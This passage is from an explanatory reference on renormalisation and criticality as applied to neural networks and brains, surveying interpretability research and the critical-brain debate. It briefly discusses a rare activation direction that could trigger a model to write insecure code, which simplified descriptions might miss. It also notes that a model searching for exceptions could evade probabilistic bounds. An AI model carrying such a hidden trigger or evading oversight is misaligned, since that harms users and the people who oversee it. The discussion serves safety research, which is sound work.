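| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.059 |

Physicists call this sequence of couplings a *flow*. It leads to K = 0, where the spins are independent and further steps change nothing, so K = 0 is a *fixed point*. The only other fixed point is an infinitely strong coupling, and any finite coupling flows away from it. A two-dimensional grid also has a phase transition between these extremes, at a coupling of about 0.44, where the grid looks statistically the same at every large scale.

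The last column of the table shows a weak magnetic field that favours "up." It grows at each step because each remaining spin takes over some of the field that acted on its removed neighbours. Quantities that grow under coarse-graining are *relevant*, and those that shrink are *irrelevant*. Suppose the couplings along the chain alternate between 0.5 and 2. The rule then becomes tanh K′ = tanh 0.5 × tanh 2, so after one step every coupling is 0.48 and the alternation, an irrelevant detail, has disappeared. A uniform chain with a coupling of 0.81 becomes the same chain after one step.

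Many different systems can flow to the same fixed point and so behave alike at large scales, which physicists call *universality*. This is the main reason for the interest in applying renormalisation to neural networks. If most of a network's details were irrelevant to its large-scale behaviour, researchers could describe it with a few relevant quantities.

### Do deep networks already renormalise?

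Early layers of an image network respond to edges and later ones to whole objects, which looks a little like repeated coarse-graining. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, tried to make the resemblance precise. They studied *restricted Boltzmann machines*, networks with a layer of visible units v that hold the data and a layer of hidden units h. Each combination of visible and hidden states has an energy E(v, h), and lower-energy combinations are more probable. Researchers can build a deep network by training one machine and then using its hidden layer as the data for another.

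The physicist Leo Kadanoff had proposed a similar scheme for spins. It introduces a smaller set of new spins, ties them to the old ones through an adjustable function T(v, h), and sums out the old ones. If H(v) is the energy function that describes the data, the mapping is

T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h)

With this choice, the network's hidden units follow the same probabilities as Kadanoff's new spins.

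The equation is exact, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. It defines T from whatever E the network has, so it holds for an untrained machine as well as a trained one. The two methods also adjust their settings for different purposes, as Mehta and Schwab acknowledge. Kadanoff's scheme is meant to preserve the system's free energy, a single number computed from the weights of all its states, while training is meant to make the network match the whole distribution of the data.

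Their experiment is more interesting. They trained a network with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on simulated 40 × 40 grids of spins close to the phase transition. Nothing in the design specified which spins were neighbours, yet each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew larger from layer to layer. The 25 units in the top layer were enough to reconstruct the rough appearance of a grid. These blocks resemble Kadanoff's, but training also penalised connections. If each unit can keep only a few connections, it helps to connect it to neighbouring spins, which are the most strongly correlated, so blocks could form whether or not the network is renormalising.

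Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, raised a more basic objection. A physicist who renormalises a gas already knows which large-scale quantities to preserve, such as how the free energy depends on temperature and pressure, and can't judge the accuracy of the result without specifying them. Renormalisation is therefore more like supervised learning, in which someone provides the right answers, whereas a Boltzmann machine receives only the raw data. Schwab and Mehta published a response in 2016, but interpretability researchers still have to decide which behaviours a simplified description should preserve before they can judge whether it is a good one.

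*Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (Koch-Janusz and Ringel, 2017) presents a way to select large-scale features without specifying them in advance. The method takes a small region of a system and skips a buffer zone around it. It then looks for a short summary of the region that shares as much information as possible with everything beyond the buffer, so anything that matters only to close neighbours drops out.

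Suppose a region contains three bits. The first matches a distant bit 90% of the time, while the other two always match each other and are unrelated to anything outside. A Boltzmann machine with one hidden unit would use that unit to represent the matching pair, since that is the only pattern within the region. The information-based method would keep the first bit, which shares 0.53 bits of information with the distant one, and discard the pair. A network can therefore compress its data well without finding any large-scale features.

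This method has worked on a range of physical systems, and later versions replace ordinary distance with the number of links between points in a graph. But it uses machine learning to study physics and doesn't show that trained neural networks do the same thing internally. It also needs a measure of distance to define the buffer.

### Scale as ease of learning

More recent theories measure scale by how easily a network learns a pattern. In a very wide network, the learned function splits into independent patterns, each with a strength λ. With P training examples and a noise level κ, the network learns a fraction λ / (λ + κ/P) of each pattern. If κ/P is 0.01, it learns 99% of a pattern with strength 1, half of one with strength 0.01, and 1% of one with strength 0.0001. With a hundred times as much data, it learns half of the weakest of these three patterns.

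*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) sums out the patterns that a network has too little data to learn. Together, these patterns change the noise level for those that remain. The calculation reproduces the *scaling laws* by which error falls as a power of the amount of data. According to the paper, earlier analogies between networks and renormalisation had not produced predictions of how well networks generalise.

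In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) added the rescaling step that the earlier work left out. They also allowed the patterns to interact weakly, as they do in networks of finite width. In physics, a single exponent gives the rate at which a disturbance grows under coarse-graining. Here the disturbance is an interaction that links patterns at every scale, so its growth has a range of possible exponents instead of a single one. They call this range a *scaling interval*. If the whole range is positive, the disturbance is still clearly relevant.

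They also find a kind of universality, in which two networks that behave differently when data are scarce become more alike as data increase, because both approach the behaviour of an infinitely wide network without interactions. They suggest that settings tuned on a small dataset can guide training on a large one if the two systems lie on the same flow, because their statistics are then comparable.

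These theories of how error falls with more data are much more than analogies, but they are less useful for interpretability because they start from networks so wide that training hardly changes their internal features. Training such a network is close to ordinary regression on a fixed list of features, so the network has few learned concepts to discover.

### Breadth as well as depth

In *Absolute abstraction* (2024, revised March 2026), Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues argue that depth provides only the coarse-graining half of renormalisation, and that the rescaling half has to come from *breadth*, the variety of the training data. For example, a network with room for a fixed number of features might learn about the animals of one planet. If its data expand to many planets, it needs a new feature for the broadest differences and must give up a finer one, such as the feature that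 distinguishes whales from dolphins.

They turn this into a repeatable step that adds a random new feature at the coarse end, drops the finest feature, and adjusts the probabilities to keep the total information constant. Repeating the step always leads to the same fixed point, which is closely related to their *Hierarchical Feature Model*. In this model, the probability of a state depends only on the finest feature present. If there are three features and each extra level of detail makes a state three times rarer, the state with no features has a probability of 59%, and the state with only the coarsest feature has 20%. The two states whose finest feature is the middle one have 6.5% each, and the four states that include the finest feature have 2.2% each.

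They tested the prediction by training small networks on increasingly varied images, starting with handwritten 2s and adding other digits, letters and pictures of clothing. In autoencoders with a 12-unit code, the code came closer to the predicted distribution as the network became deeper and the data broader. In deep stacks of Boltzmann machines, the match at a given depth improved and then worsened as the data became broader. In one case, adding photographs made the representation collapse, which the team attributes to limited capacity.

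The comparison also favours the theory because nobody knows in advance which unit should count as the coarsest. The team therefore searched for the ordering that fits best, and 12 units have 479 million possible orderings. Even a perfect match would show only that each state occurs as often as the model predicts. Two networks could match the model equally well while one represents animals and the other represents chess positions. Orientale Caputo and colleagues accept this and conclude that the information a network has learned about its data must be in the weights that decode the representation. Their fixed point is therefore a possible measure of how abstract a representation is, but researchers can't use it to work out what the representation means.

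### Scale-aware interpretability

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (February 2026), Greenspan, Berman and colleagues proposed a research programme to bring this work together. They want tools that describe a network at an adjustable level of detail and put an upper bound on the effect of whatever the description leaves out. They don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the physicist's strict sense.

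They distinguish implicit from explicit renormalisation. *Implicit* renormalisation is coarse-graining that a network does itself during training or when it processes an input. Their clearest example is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. A little noise hides fine texture, while a lot also hides the overall layout, so the noise level works as a scale. They cite Sclocchi and colleagues, who used an artificial hierarchy of features to predict what happens when a model adds noise to an image and then removes it. The chance of getting back an image of the same class should drop sharply at a critical noise level, and tests on real data confirmed this.

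In *explicit* renormalisation, a researcher simplifies a trained network, for example by grouping neurons or keeping only the strongest directions in its activations. A good explicit method should follow the network's implicit one, discarding only distinctions that the network itself treats as unimportant.

The property they most want is *separation of scales*, which means that discarded detail can change a chosen behaviour only by a small, known amount. To apply this to a language model, a researcher would choose the behaviour, such as whether the model inserts vulnerabilities into code, and an acceptable error. The method would then provide a short list of features, their order of importance, and a limit on the combined effect of everything else. Causal abstraction already asks for descriptions that survive interventions, and Greenspan and colleagues want to add an adjustable scale and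 a numerical bound. (Computational closure, which they also discuss, is a related condition for processes that unfold in time.)

They plan two products, modelled on the recent history of sparse autoencoders. Researchers at Anthropic first built a toy network that showed how features could share neurons, and within a year others had turned the idea into a practical tool. The first product would be a *toy model of renormalisation*, a small network trained on data with a known hierarchy. The second would be a *general renormalisation tool* for extracting features at several scales from real models.

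### The trouble with sparse autoencoders

The programme is partly a response to problems with sparse autoencoders, whose features depend on the size of the dictionary. A single feature for scientists in a small dictionary may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one.

The training penalty helps explain this *feature splitting*. A sparse autoencoder is penalised for every active feature, so describing a text about Einstein with separate "scientist" and "Einstein" features incurs a larger penalty than using one feature that covers both. A large dictionary has room for the combined feature. The "scientist" feature may then fail to activate on texts about Einstein, a problem researchers call *absorption*. Someone who used that feature to find every mention of a scientist would miss famous ones such as Einstein.

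Greenspan and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features across training runs. At least some features must therefore depend on the autoencoder as well as on the network. Greenspan and colleagues also point out that a dictionary can omit important features. Working directly with neurons, as Cammarata proposes, avoids this variation between runs because the units are fixed in advance, but it doesn't provide a coarser level of description.

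From the point of view of renormalisation, splitting isn't necessarily a fault, because things that look identical at low resolution should separate at high resolution. But nobody knows which dictionary size matches the distinctions the network itself makes.

Two newer designs build several levels into one dictionary. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each has to reconstruct the activations by itself. The smallest has too few features to represent every scientist separately, so it has to keep the general scientist feature, and the larger ones add detail. A *matching pursuit* autoencoder chooses features one at a time. If an activation is [4, 1] and the dictionary contains the directions [1, 0] and [0, 1], it first chooses [1, 0], subtracts 4 times that direction, and then chooses [0, 1] to reconstruct what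 remains. The features it chooses early tend to be coarser.

Greenspan and colleagues think the agreement between these designs makes it more likely that networks organise features from coarse to fine. It is some evidence, but both designs favour whatever explains activation most efficiently, so they would probably produce a similar ordering even if the network had no such organisation. Testing the designs on networks with a known hierarchy would be more informative.

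### What exists so far

As of February 2026, neither of the two planned products existed, but the programme had several components. Aryeh Brill has released code that generates data in nested clusters, based on a percolation model Brill developed to explain scaling laws. Because the true hierarchy is known, researchers can check whether a tool recovers it. Berman and Stapleton have proposed a scale for language models based on how text divides into tokens. Mack and colleagues are developing probabilistic autoencoders that arrange their features in a hierarchy, but Greenspan and colleagues list that work as forthcoming and give no results.

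Jennifer Lin has proposed finding features with the *tangent kernel*, a table of how much a small training step on one input would change the network's output on another. For example, a step on one picture of a cat might change the output a lot for other cats and very little for trucks. The table's strongest patterns are candidate features, and a sharp drop in strength after the first few would suggest how many to keep. The method doesn't assume that every feature is a direction in activation space. Greenspan and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis about how to identify features. The table also becomes very large for a big model.

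Two related methods have worked on small problems. One discards combinations of weights that the data can't determine because changing them hardly alters the network's predictions. Researchers have used it to prune a toy autoencoder. The other, NCoder, summarises images by the correlations among their pixels. On handwritten digits, correlations among at most three pixels at a time were enough to generate images that a classifier could recognise. These results are encouraging, but recognising digits is far easier than describing what a language model does.

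A post on the personal blog Fruit of Preterition proposes a more concrete way to choose the scale. It uses the tangent kernel to define a random walk in which the walker is more likely to step between strongly linked items. Groups of items that the walker rarely leaves become the macro states. The walk's *eigenvalues* determine the number of groups. Each eigenvalue gives the fraction of a pattern in the walker's position probabilities that remains after one step.

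The city with four streets and two neighbourhoods, from the start of this reference, shows how this works. Its transition table has eigenvalues of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Two eigenvalues lie above the large gap between 0.8 and 0.2, so the method finds two groups, which are the neighbourhoods. The walker loses most of the information about its starting neighbourhood in about 4.5 steps, and most of the information about its exact starting street in less than one. The lack of a clear gap would be a warning that no coarse description at this level is trustworthy.

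An advantage of the proposal is that the number of macro states depends on the network rather than the researcher's taste. But the post reports no experiments, and it includes the caveat that finding a group this way doesn't show that the group performs a computation. Another caveat in the post is that without a fixed point, the method is only "inspired by RG" (the renormalisation group, physicists' name for the theory).

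### Which way is coarser?

Neural networks have no natural scale like the one set by the known distances between atoms in a spin chain. Peraza Coppola and colleagues write that nobody has a precise definition of scale for data or models, let alone a standard one. Candidates include the noise level in a diffusion model, the length of a stretch of text, the strength of a pattern in a kernel, and depth. Detail can even decrease along one candidate and increase along another. A network discards detail when it turns a photograph into the label "cat," but it gains detail during training, as more data let it tell more cases apart.

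Distance matters because physicists use it to decide which links to drop, which keeps renormalisation manageable. In the spin chain, removing a spin affects only its two neighbours. On a square grid, removing a spin links its four neighbours to one another and adds a joint interaction among all four. Each further step creates longer links, so the result is exact but soon becomes too complicated to use. Physicists therefore choose schemes in which distant links stay weak, and drop those links. A transformer's attention can connect the first word of a document to the last in a single layer, so its weak links may not be the distant ones.

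Greenspan and colleagues reply that many schemes in physics lead to the same large-scale theory, so researchers may not need to find the one correct scale. This is reasonable, but physicists learned which schemes agree by checking them against measurements and exact solutions. For language models, researchers would first need a few cases where the right answer is known.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick consider it a mostly semantic question what counts as renormalisation. They care more about whether ideas such as fixed points give "concrete insight into machine learning algorithms." By that standard, the work on scaling laws has partly succeeded, but the work on interpretability hasn't yet.

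### Small parts with large effects

Most practical methods rank features by size and discard the smallest, but a small feature can have a large effect. Suppose one direction in a network's activations is zero on all inputs except one in a million, where its value is 10. Its mean square is 0.0001, compared with about 1 for an ordinary direction, so a method that keeps the largest directions would discard it. If that direction detects the trigger that makes a model write insecure code, the simplified description would omit a feature that safety researchers need.

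Many small effects can also combine. Suppose a description omits 1,000 features, each of which can change the output by at most 0.001. If their effects have random signs, the total is typically about 0.03, but it can reach 1 if they all push in the same direction. Tests on ordinary inputs would show an error of about 0.03, but an attacker or an unusual input might produce one 30 times larger.

According to its title, the programme offers worst-case guarantees, which would have to cover that larger figure. In a footnote, however, Greenspan and colleagues say that they would ideally like a strict limit on every discarded component, but think a probabilistic bound is reasonably achievable. A probabilistic bound would still help estimate how often a simplified description goes wrong, but it would offer little protection against a model or person that searches for the exceptions.

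They list four things that may have gone wrong if removing fine detail damages the behaviour that a description was meant to preserve:

1. **Wrong direction.** The method orders features along a scale that the network doesn't use.
2. **Wrong cutoff.** The scale is right, but the method discards too much or stops at a level that doesn't match the network's features.
3. **Wrong measure of relevance.** The computation needs detail that the method counts as unimportant.
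4. **A dangerously irrelevant feature.** The feature shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour. Physicists know of such cases too.

All four problems can lower performance, so a drop alone doesn't show which one to fix. Some are easier to check than others. If restoring a few discarded features repairs the behaviour, the cutoff was probably too coarse. If restoring them from largest to smallest hardly helps until one tiny feature returns, the fourth problem is a good candidate.

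A more serious problem arises when performance holds up only because nobody has tried the input that matters. Méloux and colleagues' metric partly addresses this by randomly disturbing the parts of a system that a description omits. A stricter test would search for the disturbance that changes the chosen behaviour most. Finding a change larger than the stated limit would disprove the claim of separation, while failing to find one would support the claim without proving it. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous bounds first in toy models and under restricted conditions. For realistic networks, they suggest testing whether disturbances to the discarded directions have only small effects.

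## Do brains and networks work near a critical point?

A grid of spins at its phase transition looks statistically the same at every large scale. Physicists call a system in this state *critical*. Correlations extend across the whole system, and a small disturbance can have effects of almost any size. Some neuroscientists think that healthy brains keep themselves close to a critical point, and some machine-learning researchers have reported similar behaviour in artificial networks.

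### Avalanches in a branching process

The simplest model of a critical brain is a *branching process*, in which each active neuron activates σ others on average at the next step. If σ is 0.9, one active neuron leads to an average of 0.12 active neurons after 20 steps, so activity dies out. If σ is 1.1, the average is 6.7 and still growing. At exactly 1, the average stays at 1, but most *avalanches*, the bursts of activity that start from one neuron, stop almost at once and a few become huge. When σ is below 1, the average avalanche involves 1/(1 − σ) neurons, which is 10 at 0.9, 100 at 0.99, and grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

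To see how often avalanches of each size occur at the critical value, suppose that every active neuron activates either two others or none, with equal probability. We process the active neurons one at a time and count those still waiting, starting at 1. Each step removes one neuron from the count and adds two or none, so the count is equally likely to go up or down by 1. The avalanche ends when the count reaches zero, and its size s is the number of neurons processed.

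The chance that the ups and downs leave the count at zero after s turns shrinks in proportion to 1/√s. The count must also not have reached zero earlier, which is true of only one in s of the possible orderings. Multiplying the two gives, for large odd s,

P(s) ≈ 0.8 / s^(3/2)

An avalanche ten times as large is therefore about 32 times as rare, whatever size we start from. This relation is a *power law* with an exponent of 3/2, and it looks like a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The durations of avalanches also follow a power law, with an exponent of 2.

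These exponents do little to identify the mechanism. *Neuronal avalanche dynamics indicates different universality classes in neuronal cultures* notes that almost all models that drive themselves to a critical point reduce to this same branching process if activity never returns to a place it has already visited.

A critical network is also hard to distinguish from one that is only close to critical. Lowering σ to 0.9 in the two-or-none model reduces the frequency of 61-neuron avalanches, relative to the smallest ones, by only about a quarter. It makes 1,001-neuron avalanches about 150 times rarer, but a small recording would never capture them.

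### Slices of rat cortex

In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported avalanches of activity in slices of rat cortex, which they recorded with a grid of 60 electrodes. They divided 70 hours of recordings from seven cultured slices into bins a few milliseconds long, and treated each unbroken run of bins with activity as one avalanche. Avalanche sizes, measured by the number of electrodes involved, followed a power law with an exponent of 1.50. The distribution of durations began with an exponent close to 2.

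They also measured σ directly. For avalanches that began at a single electrode, it averaged 1.04, and it fell to 0.7 when they randomly shifted the recorded times by up to 4 milliseconds. When they gave the slices a drug that blocks inhibition, the power law disappeared and most events were either tiny or involved all the electrodes, as in epileptic tissue. The drug experiment is probably the best evidence, because it shows that the power law depends on the state of the tissue and not only on the electrodes.

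The exponent depends partly on the researcher's choice of bin width. Wider bins merge small avalanches into larger ones, which lowers the exponent. Beggs and Plenz got 1.5 by matching the bin width to the average interval between events. *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep* reports that in recordings from inside human brains, the exponent fell from about 3.1 to 1.3 as the bin width increased more than a hundredfold, although the sizes followed a power law throughout.

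### Why a brain might want to be critical

A signal fades before it reaches the output if σ is well below 1, and any signal activates nearly everything if σ is well above 1. In both cases, the output carries little information about the input. Beggs and Plenz simulated small layered networks and found that the information passing from input to output peaked when σ was close to 1.

A related claim is that networks near the critical point have a wider *dynamic range*, the span of stimulus strengths that a network can tell apart. If σ is 0.5, each neuron that a faint stimulus activates leads to two activations in total, while at 0.99 it leads to 100. A very strong stimulus activates nearly every neuron in both cases. The network near the critical point can thus detect fainter stimuli without losing the ability to tell strong ones apart. It also takes longer to settle after each stimulus, which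 is a disadvantage for an animal that has to react quickly.

In *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, Erdi and Ribeiro (2026) add sensitivity and flexible coordination to the proposed benefits of criticality. They also describe work by Rajpal and colleagues that links long-range correlations near criticality to increased synergy in the visual cortex of awake mice during visual stimulation.

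Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, makes the strongest claim in WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, saying, "Brains need to reach criticality to think, remember and learn." Müller, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Critical dynamics predicts cognitive performance and provides a common framework*, used several days of recordings from inside the brains of people with epilepsy and found that patients whose brain activity was closer to critical did better on cognitive tests. But a correlation in a patient group falls far short of showing that thinking requires criticality.

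The serious hypothesis is that brains stay near a critical point. Strictly speaking, no brain can be critical, because the textbook definition applies only to infinitely large systems, as Beggs accepts in Quanta Magazine's *Brains May Teeter Near Their Tipping Point* (2018). Researchers therefore have to specify how close to the critical point brains stay.

### Power laws without criticality

Power laws have many causes, and some don't involve a critical point. If a monkey hits two letter keys and a space bar at random, each extra letter makes a particular word three times rarer and doubles the number of possible words, so word frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.6.

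Touboul and Destexhe (2009) raised this problem for brain recordings in *Can power-law scaling and neuronal avalanches arise from stochastic dynamics?* In voltage recordings from eight sites in the cortex of awake cats, they counted dips below a threshold, which tend to accompany the firing of neurons. Avalanche sizes looked like a power law when the threshold was strict, but an exponential fit better when it was looser. Shuffling the times of the dips gave similar results, and so did simulated noise. The apparent power laws also failed a stricter statistical test that a simulated network known to be critical passed.

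Klaus, Yu and Plenz replied with formal tests on avalanche data in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* (2011). A power law fitted significantly better than the exponential, lognormal and gamma distributions. This is good evidence that the straight lines on log-log plots were not an illusion, but it doesn't show what produced them.

A later simulation showed that a network can produce power-law avalanches without being near a critical point. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, Touboul and Destexhe (2015) simulated a standard network of spiking neurons in which inhibition outweighs excitation, and kept it well away from any transition. The network recovered from disturbances within milliseconds, whereas a critical system recovers slowly. Its avalanches still followed power laws, with exponents of 1.42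 for size and 2.11 for duration. Avalanches of different durations also had the same average shape after rescaling, which researchers had treated as further evidence of criticality. Independent random units produced the same power laws.

The network did fail one test. Suppose an avalanche of duration D typically has a size proportional to D^γ. An avalanche then outlasts D about as often as it outgrows the matching size, and if sizes and durations follow power laws with exponents τ and α, this requires

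γ = (α − 1) / (τ − 1)

For the critical branching process, γ is (2 − 1) / (1.5 − 1), or 2. The simulated network should have had a γ of 2.64, but its measured γ was 1.50.

Many researchers now use this *crackling-noise relation* as the stricter test. It let them ask whether brains actively maintain criticality as a set point, a prediction that WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019) describes as previously untested. Ma, Hengen and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of freely moving rats for nine days and deprived them of vision in one eye. The signs of criticality broke down and then returned over about two days. A fixed artifact of the recording method is unlikely to have produced that recovery.

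### Coarse-graining a thousand neurons

Renormalisation offers a different test. Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, recorded 1,485 cells in the hippocampus of a mouse running along a virtual track. The team paired the cells with the most strongly correlated activity, rather than physical neighbours, because hippocampal neurons connect over long distances. They added each pair's signals, rescaled the result and repeated the process until each cluster contained 256 cells.

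Sums of independent signals approach a bell curve as more signals are added, but the distribution of these sums changed little from step to step and settled into a roughly exponential shape. This suggests a fixed point of the kind found at a phase transition. The chance that a whole cluster was silent also fell more slowly with cluster size than it would if the cells were independent. By the fitted law, a cluster of 256 cells is silent about as often as 125 independent cells would be. Activity also changed more slowly in larger clusters, by about 8% for each doubling in size. Two other mice gave the same exponents within the error bars.

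The regularity across animals is impressive, since no two mice have the same network of neurons. But the power laws hold only over short ranges, and one covered little more than a factor of ten.

The team also checked whether place cells could explain the result. They simulated cells that responded to position as the real ones did but were otherwise independent, and the scaling disappeared. However, *Place-cell heterogeneity underlies power-laws in hippocampal activity* (2025) traces the same kinds of scaling to differences among place cells.

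A more general rival explanation is a hidden shared input. If many neurons respond to how alert an animal is, they will become active and fall silent together, even if none of them affects any other. In *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, Morrell and colleagues (2020) simulated unconnected neurons driven by a few slowly changing hidden variables. The model reproduced, within experimental error, the scaling that Meshulam's team had found.

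It can also pass the avalanche test. In *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg, 2023), 1,024 unconnected neurons with five hidden inputs satisfied the crackling-noise relation:

| System | Size exponent τ | Duration exponent α | γ predicted | γ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spiking network far from a transition | 1.42 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 1.50 |
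| Unconnected neurons, five hidden inputs | 1.89 | 2.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Typical brain recordings | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.3 |

This needed no fine-tuning. A single hidden input worked as well, provided it changed slowly enough. The derivation of the relation helps explain why, because it assumes power laws and a tight link between size and duration but no phase transition. The table also shows that typical recordings are closer to the hidden-input model than to the simple branching process that inspired the hypothesis.

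The hidden-input model shows that neither test can distinguish a network near a phase transition from a population that follows a few slow signals. It doesn't refute the critical-brain hypothesis, because Morrell and colleagues leave open where the slow inputs come from, and large fluctuations within the recorded circuit could produce them.

### Where the debate stands

Hengen and the physicist Woodrow Shew are confident that brains work near a critical point. Their *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* analyses 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024 and attributes a long-standing controversy to one choice of method that has no bearing on the underlying dynamics. This may well explain why laboratories disagreed about whether their data looked critical. It doesn't solve the hidden-input problem, because more datasets don't help if critical dynamics and hidden inputs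 can both pass the test.

Much of the work in 2026 is about measurement. According to Erdi and Ribeiro's summary, Li and colleagues applied the coarse-graining analysis to a network with fixed dynamics and found that binning and signal processing alone could heavily distort the exponents. *Power Laws in Empirical Eigenvalue Spectra* recommends that researchers stop inferring power laws from lines that look straight and report how their exponents depend on the number of neurons and recording length.

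*Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series* fits a model that predicts each value of a signal from earlier values, then measures how far that model is from a critical one. In the simplest such model, each value is a fraction of the previous one plus noise. At a fraction of 0.9, a disturbance fades substantially within about ten steps. At 0.99 it takes about a hundred, and at 1 it never fades. This distance is easier to compare between animals than a yes-or-no answer, though a slow hidden input would presumably also shrink it, even if the system itself were no closer to critical.

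Sederberg (2026) points out in *How the brain dances across critical boundaries* that a critically tuned model misses occasional reorganisations in how brain areas work together. The article discusses a new study that accounts for them by adding modulatory control near a critical point.

Studies have established well that brain activity has roughly scale-free statistics over a limited range. A nearby phase transition is a plausible cause, but this has not yet been shown. The claim that brains stay near such a transition because it is best for thinking has the least support.

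### The edge of chaos

The critical point of a deep artificial network is much easier to establish than the brain's, because we can calculate it. In an untrained network with random weights, each layer multiplies the difference between the activations for two similar inputs by roughly the same factor. Over 50 layers, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the difference to about 0.005 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it about 117 times larger. The critical point is a factor of 1, which researchers call the *edge of chaos*. Below it, all inputs end up producing similar activations, and above it, even nearly identical inputs end up producing unrelated ones.

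Suppose a network's units turn negative sums into zero, and each unit has n inputs with random weights that have an average of zero and a variance of v/n. The average square of the sums is then v times the average square of the inputs. Setting the negative sums to zero halves it, so each layer multiplies the average square by v/2 and typical sizes by √(v/2). Small differences grow or shrink by the same factor, which is 0.9 when v is 1.62, 1.1 when v is 2.42, and exactly 1 when v is 2. This is why engineers commonly start such networks with a v of 2.

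Training depends on this because the signal used to correct the weights travels backwards through the same layers. With a factor of 0.9 per layer, the first of 50 layers receives a signal about 200 times weaker than the last, and with 1.1 it receives one over 100 times stronger. Schoenholz and colleagues showed in 2016 that random networks can be trained at greater depths the closer they start to the edge. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues used careful initialisation to train image networks with 10,000 layers. Transformers are less sensitive to their starting weights because their layers only add to the residual stream.

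This is a clear success for the idea of criticality, and more practical than anything in the brain literature. But it explains only why a network can begin to learn. The calculation doesn't use the data, so its result is the same whether the network is about to learn Othello or street routes. It also averages over all directions, while a trained network has to treat directions differently. For example, a network that classifies animals should enlarge the difference between a cat and a small dog and shrink the difference between two backgrounds. The average factor could be 1 both for that network and for one that had learned nothing.

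### Temperature and power laws in language models

Language models have a setting called *temperature*, named after the physical quantity, that controls how randomly they choose the next token. If a model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 99% and 1%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 75% and 25%.

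Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, in *Critical Phase Transition in Large Language Models* (2024), generated text at many temperatures, labelled each word with its part of speech and measured correlations between labels far apart in the text. At low temperatures the text repeated itself, and at high temperatures it was often incomprehensible. Between the two they found a point where correlations faded as a power law and the text took a long time to settle into its typical statistics, much as in human writing.

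That similarity suggests an explanation that doesn't require a critical point. Training pushes a model to reproduce the statistics of human text, which depend on hidden variables that change slowly, such as the topic. A model that has learned to follow topics would show long-range correlations for the same reason that unconnected neurons with a shared input do.

There is also a theoretical problem with calling this a phase transition. A model such as GPT-2 reads a limited number of tokens at a time, so during long generation its output is a Markov chain with a very large but finite number of states. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of appearing, so correlations must eventually fall exponentially. Like the one-dimensional row of spins, the model has no exact transition at a non-zero temperature, though it could look critical over any length of text that people generate.

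More important for interpretability, changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights or the activations it computes for a given text. The transition is a property of the loop in which the model reads its own output, so it isn't by itself evidence of a reorganisation inside the network.

Power laws in the weights are at least a property of the network itself. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney compared the weight matrices of large trained networks with random ones. They looked at the squared singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In a random matrix, these values stay within a predictable range. In the trained networks, many were far above that range, and their tail resembled a power law. The exponent helped predict, without test data, which models in a family would perform best on new data.

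A trained network can have heavy-tailed weights without being near a critical point. The weights may reflect the strongly uneven statistics of natural images and text, and noise in training can also produce heavy tails. Uneven data can produce some of the same pattern in an untrained network's activations, so researchers again need an untrained copy as a control. Guth and Ménard's finding that the weight statistics became scale-free at the peak in test error is more informative, because they compared networks on both sides of that peak.

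Sederberg uses music to illustrate that similar statistics don't imply similar structure. Music of many genres has power-law fluctuations in pitch and loudness. Some random processes also have power-law fluctuations, but they lack the structure of a Beethoven piece.

### What interpretability can take from this

Criticality is most useful as a warning that small errors in a simplified description can lead to large errors in its predictions. In the branching process, raising σ from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the average avalanche from 50 neurons to 100. A description that put σ at 0.98 when the true value was 0.99 would therefore predict avalanches half the true average size. Greenspan and colleagues include a description's distance from a critical point among the questions that any renormalisation scheme for networks should address, and this sensitivity is a good reason to ask it. The bounds they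 want on discarded detail would be hardest to obtain near a critical point, where small effects grow most.

Researchers can still use the warning without establishing a phase transition or finding a power law. They can make a small change to a trained network's activations on a particular input and measure how much that change has grown by the time it reaches the output. Inputs with unusually large growth deserve closer attention.

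Criticality is a much weaker source of higher-level variables, largely because of universality. If a sandpile and a slice of cortex can have the same exponent, the exponent carries almost no information about what either computes.

Signs of a transition could still help researchers decide where to run causal tests. If the variation between training runs peaks at a certain point in training, or a model's answers become erratic at a certain steering strength, researchers can test the model on either side of that point. If the same internal variables pass the tests on both sides, the model's behaviour changed but its representation did not.
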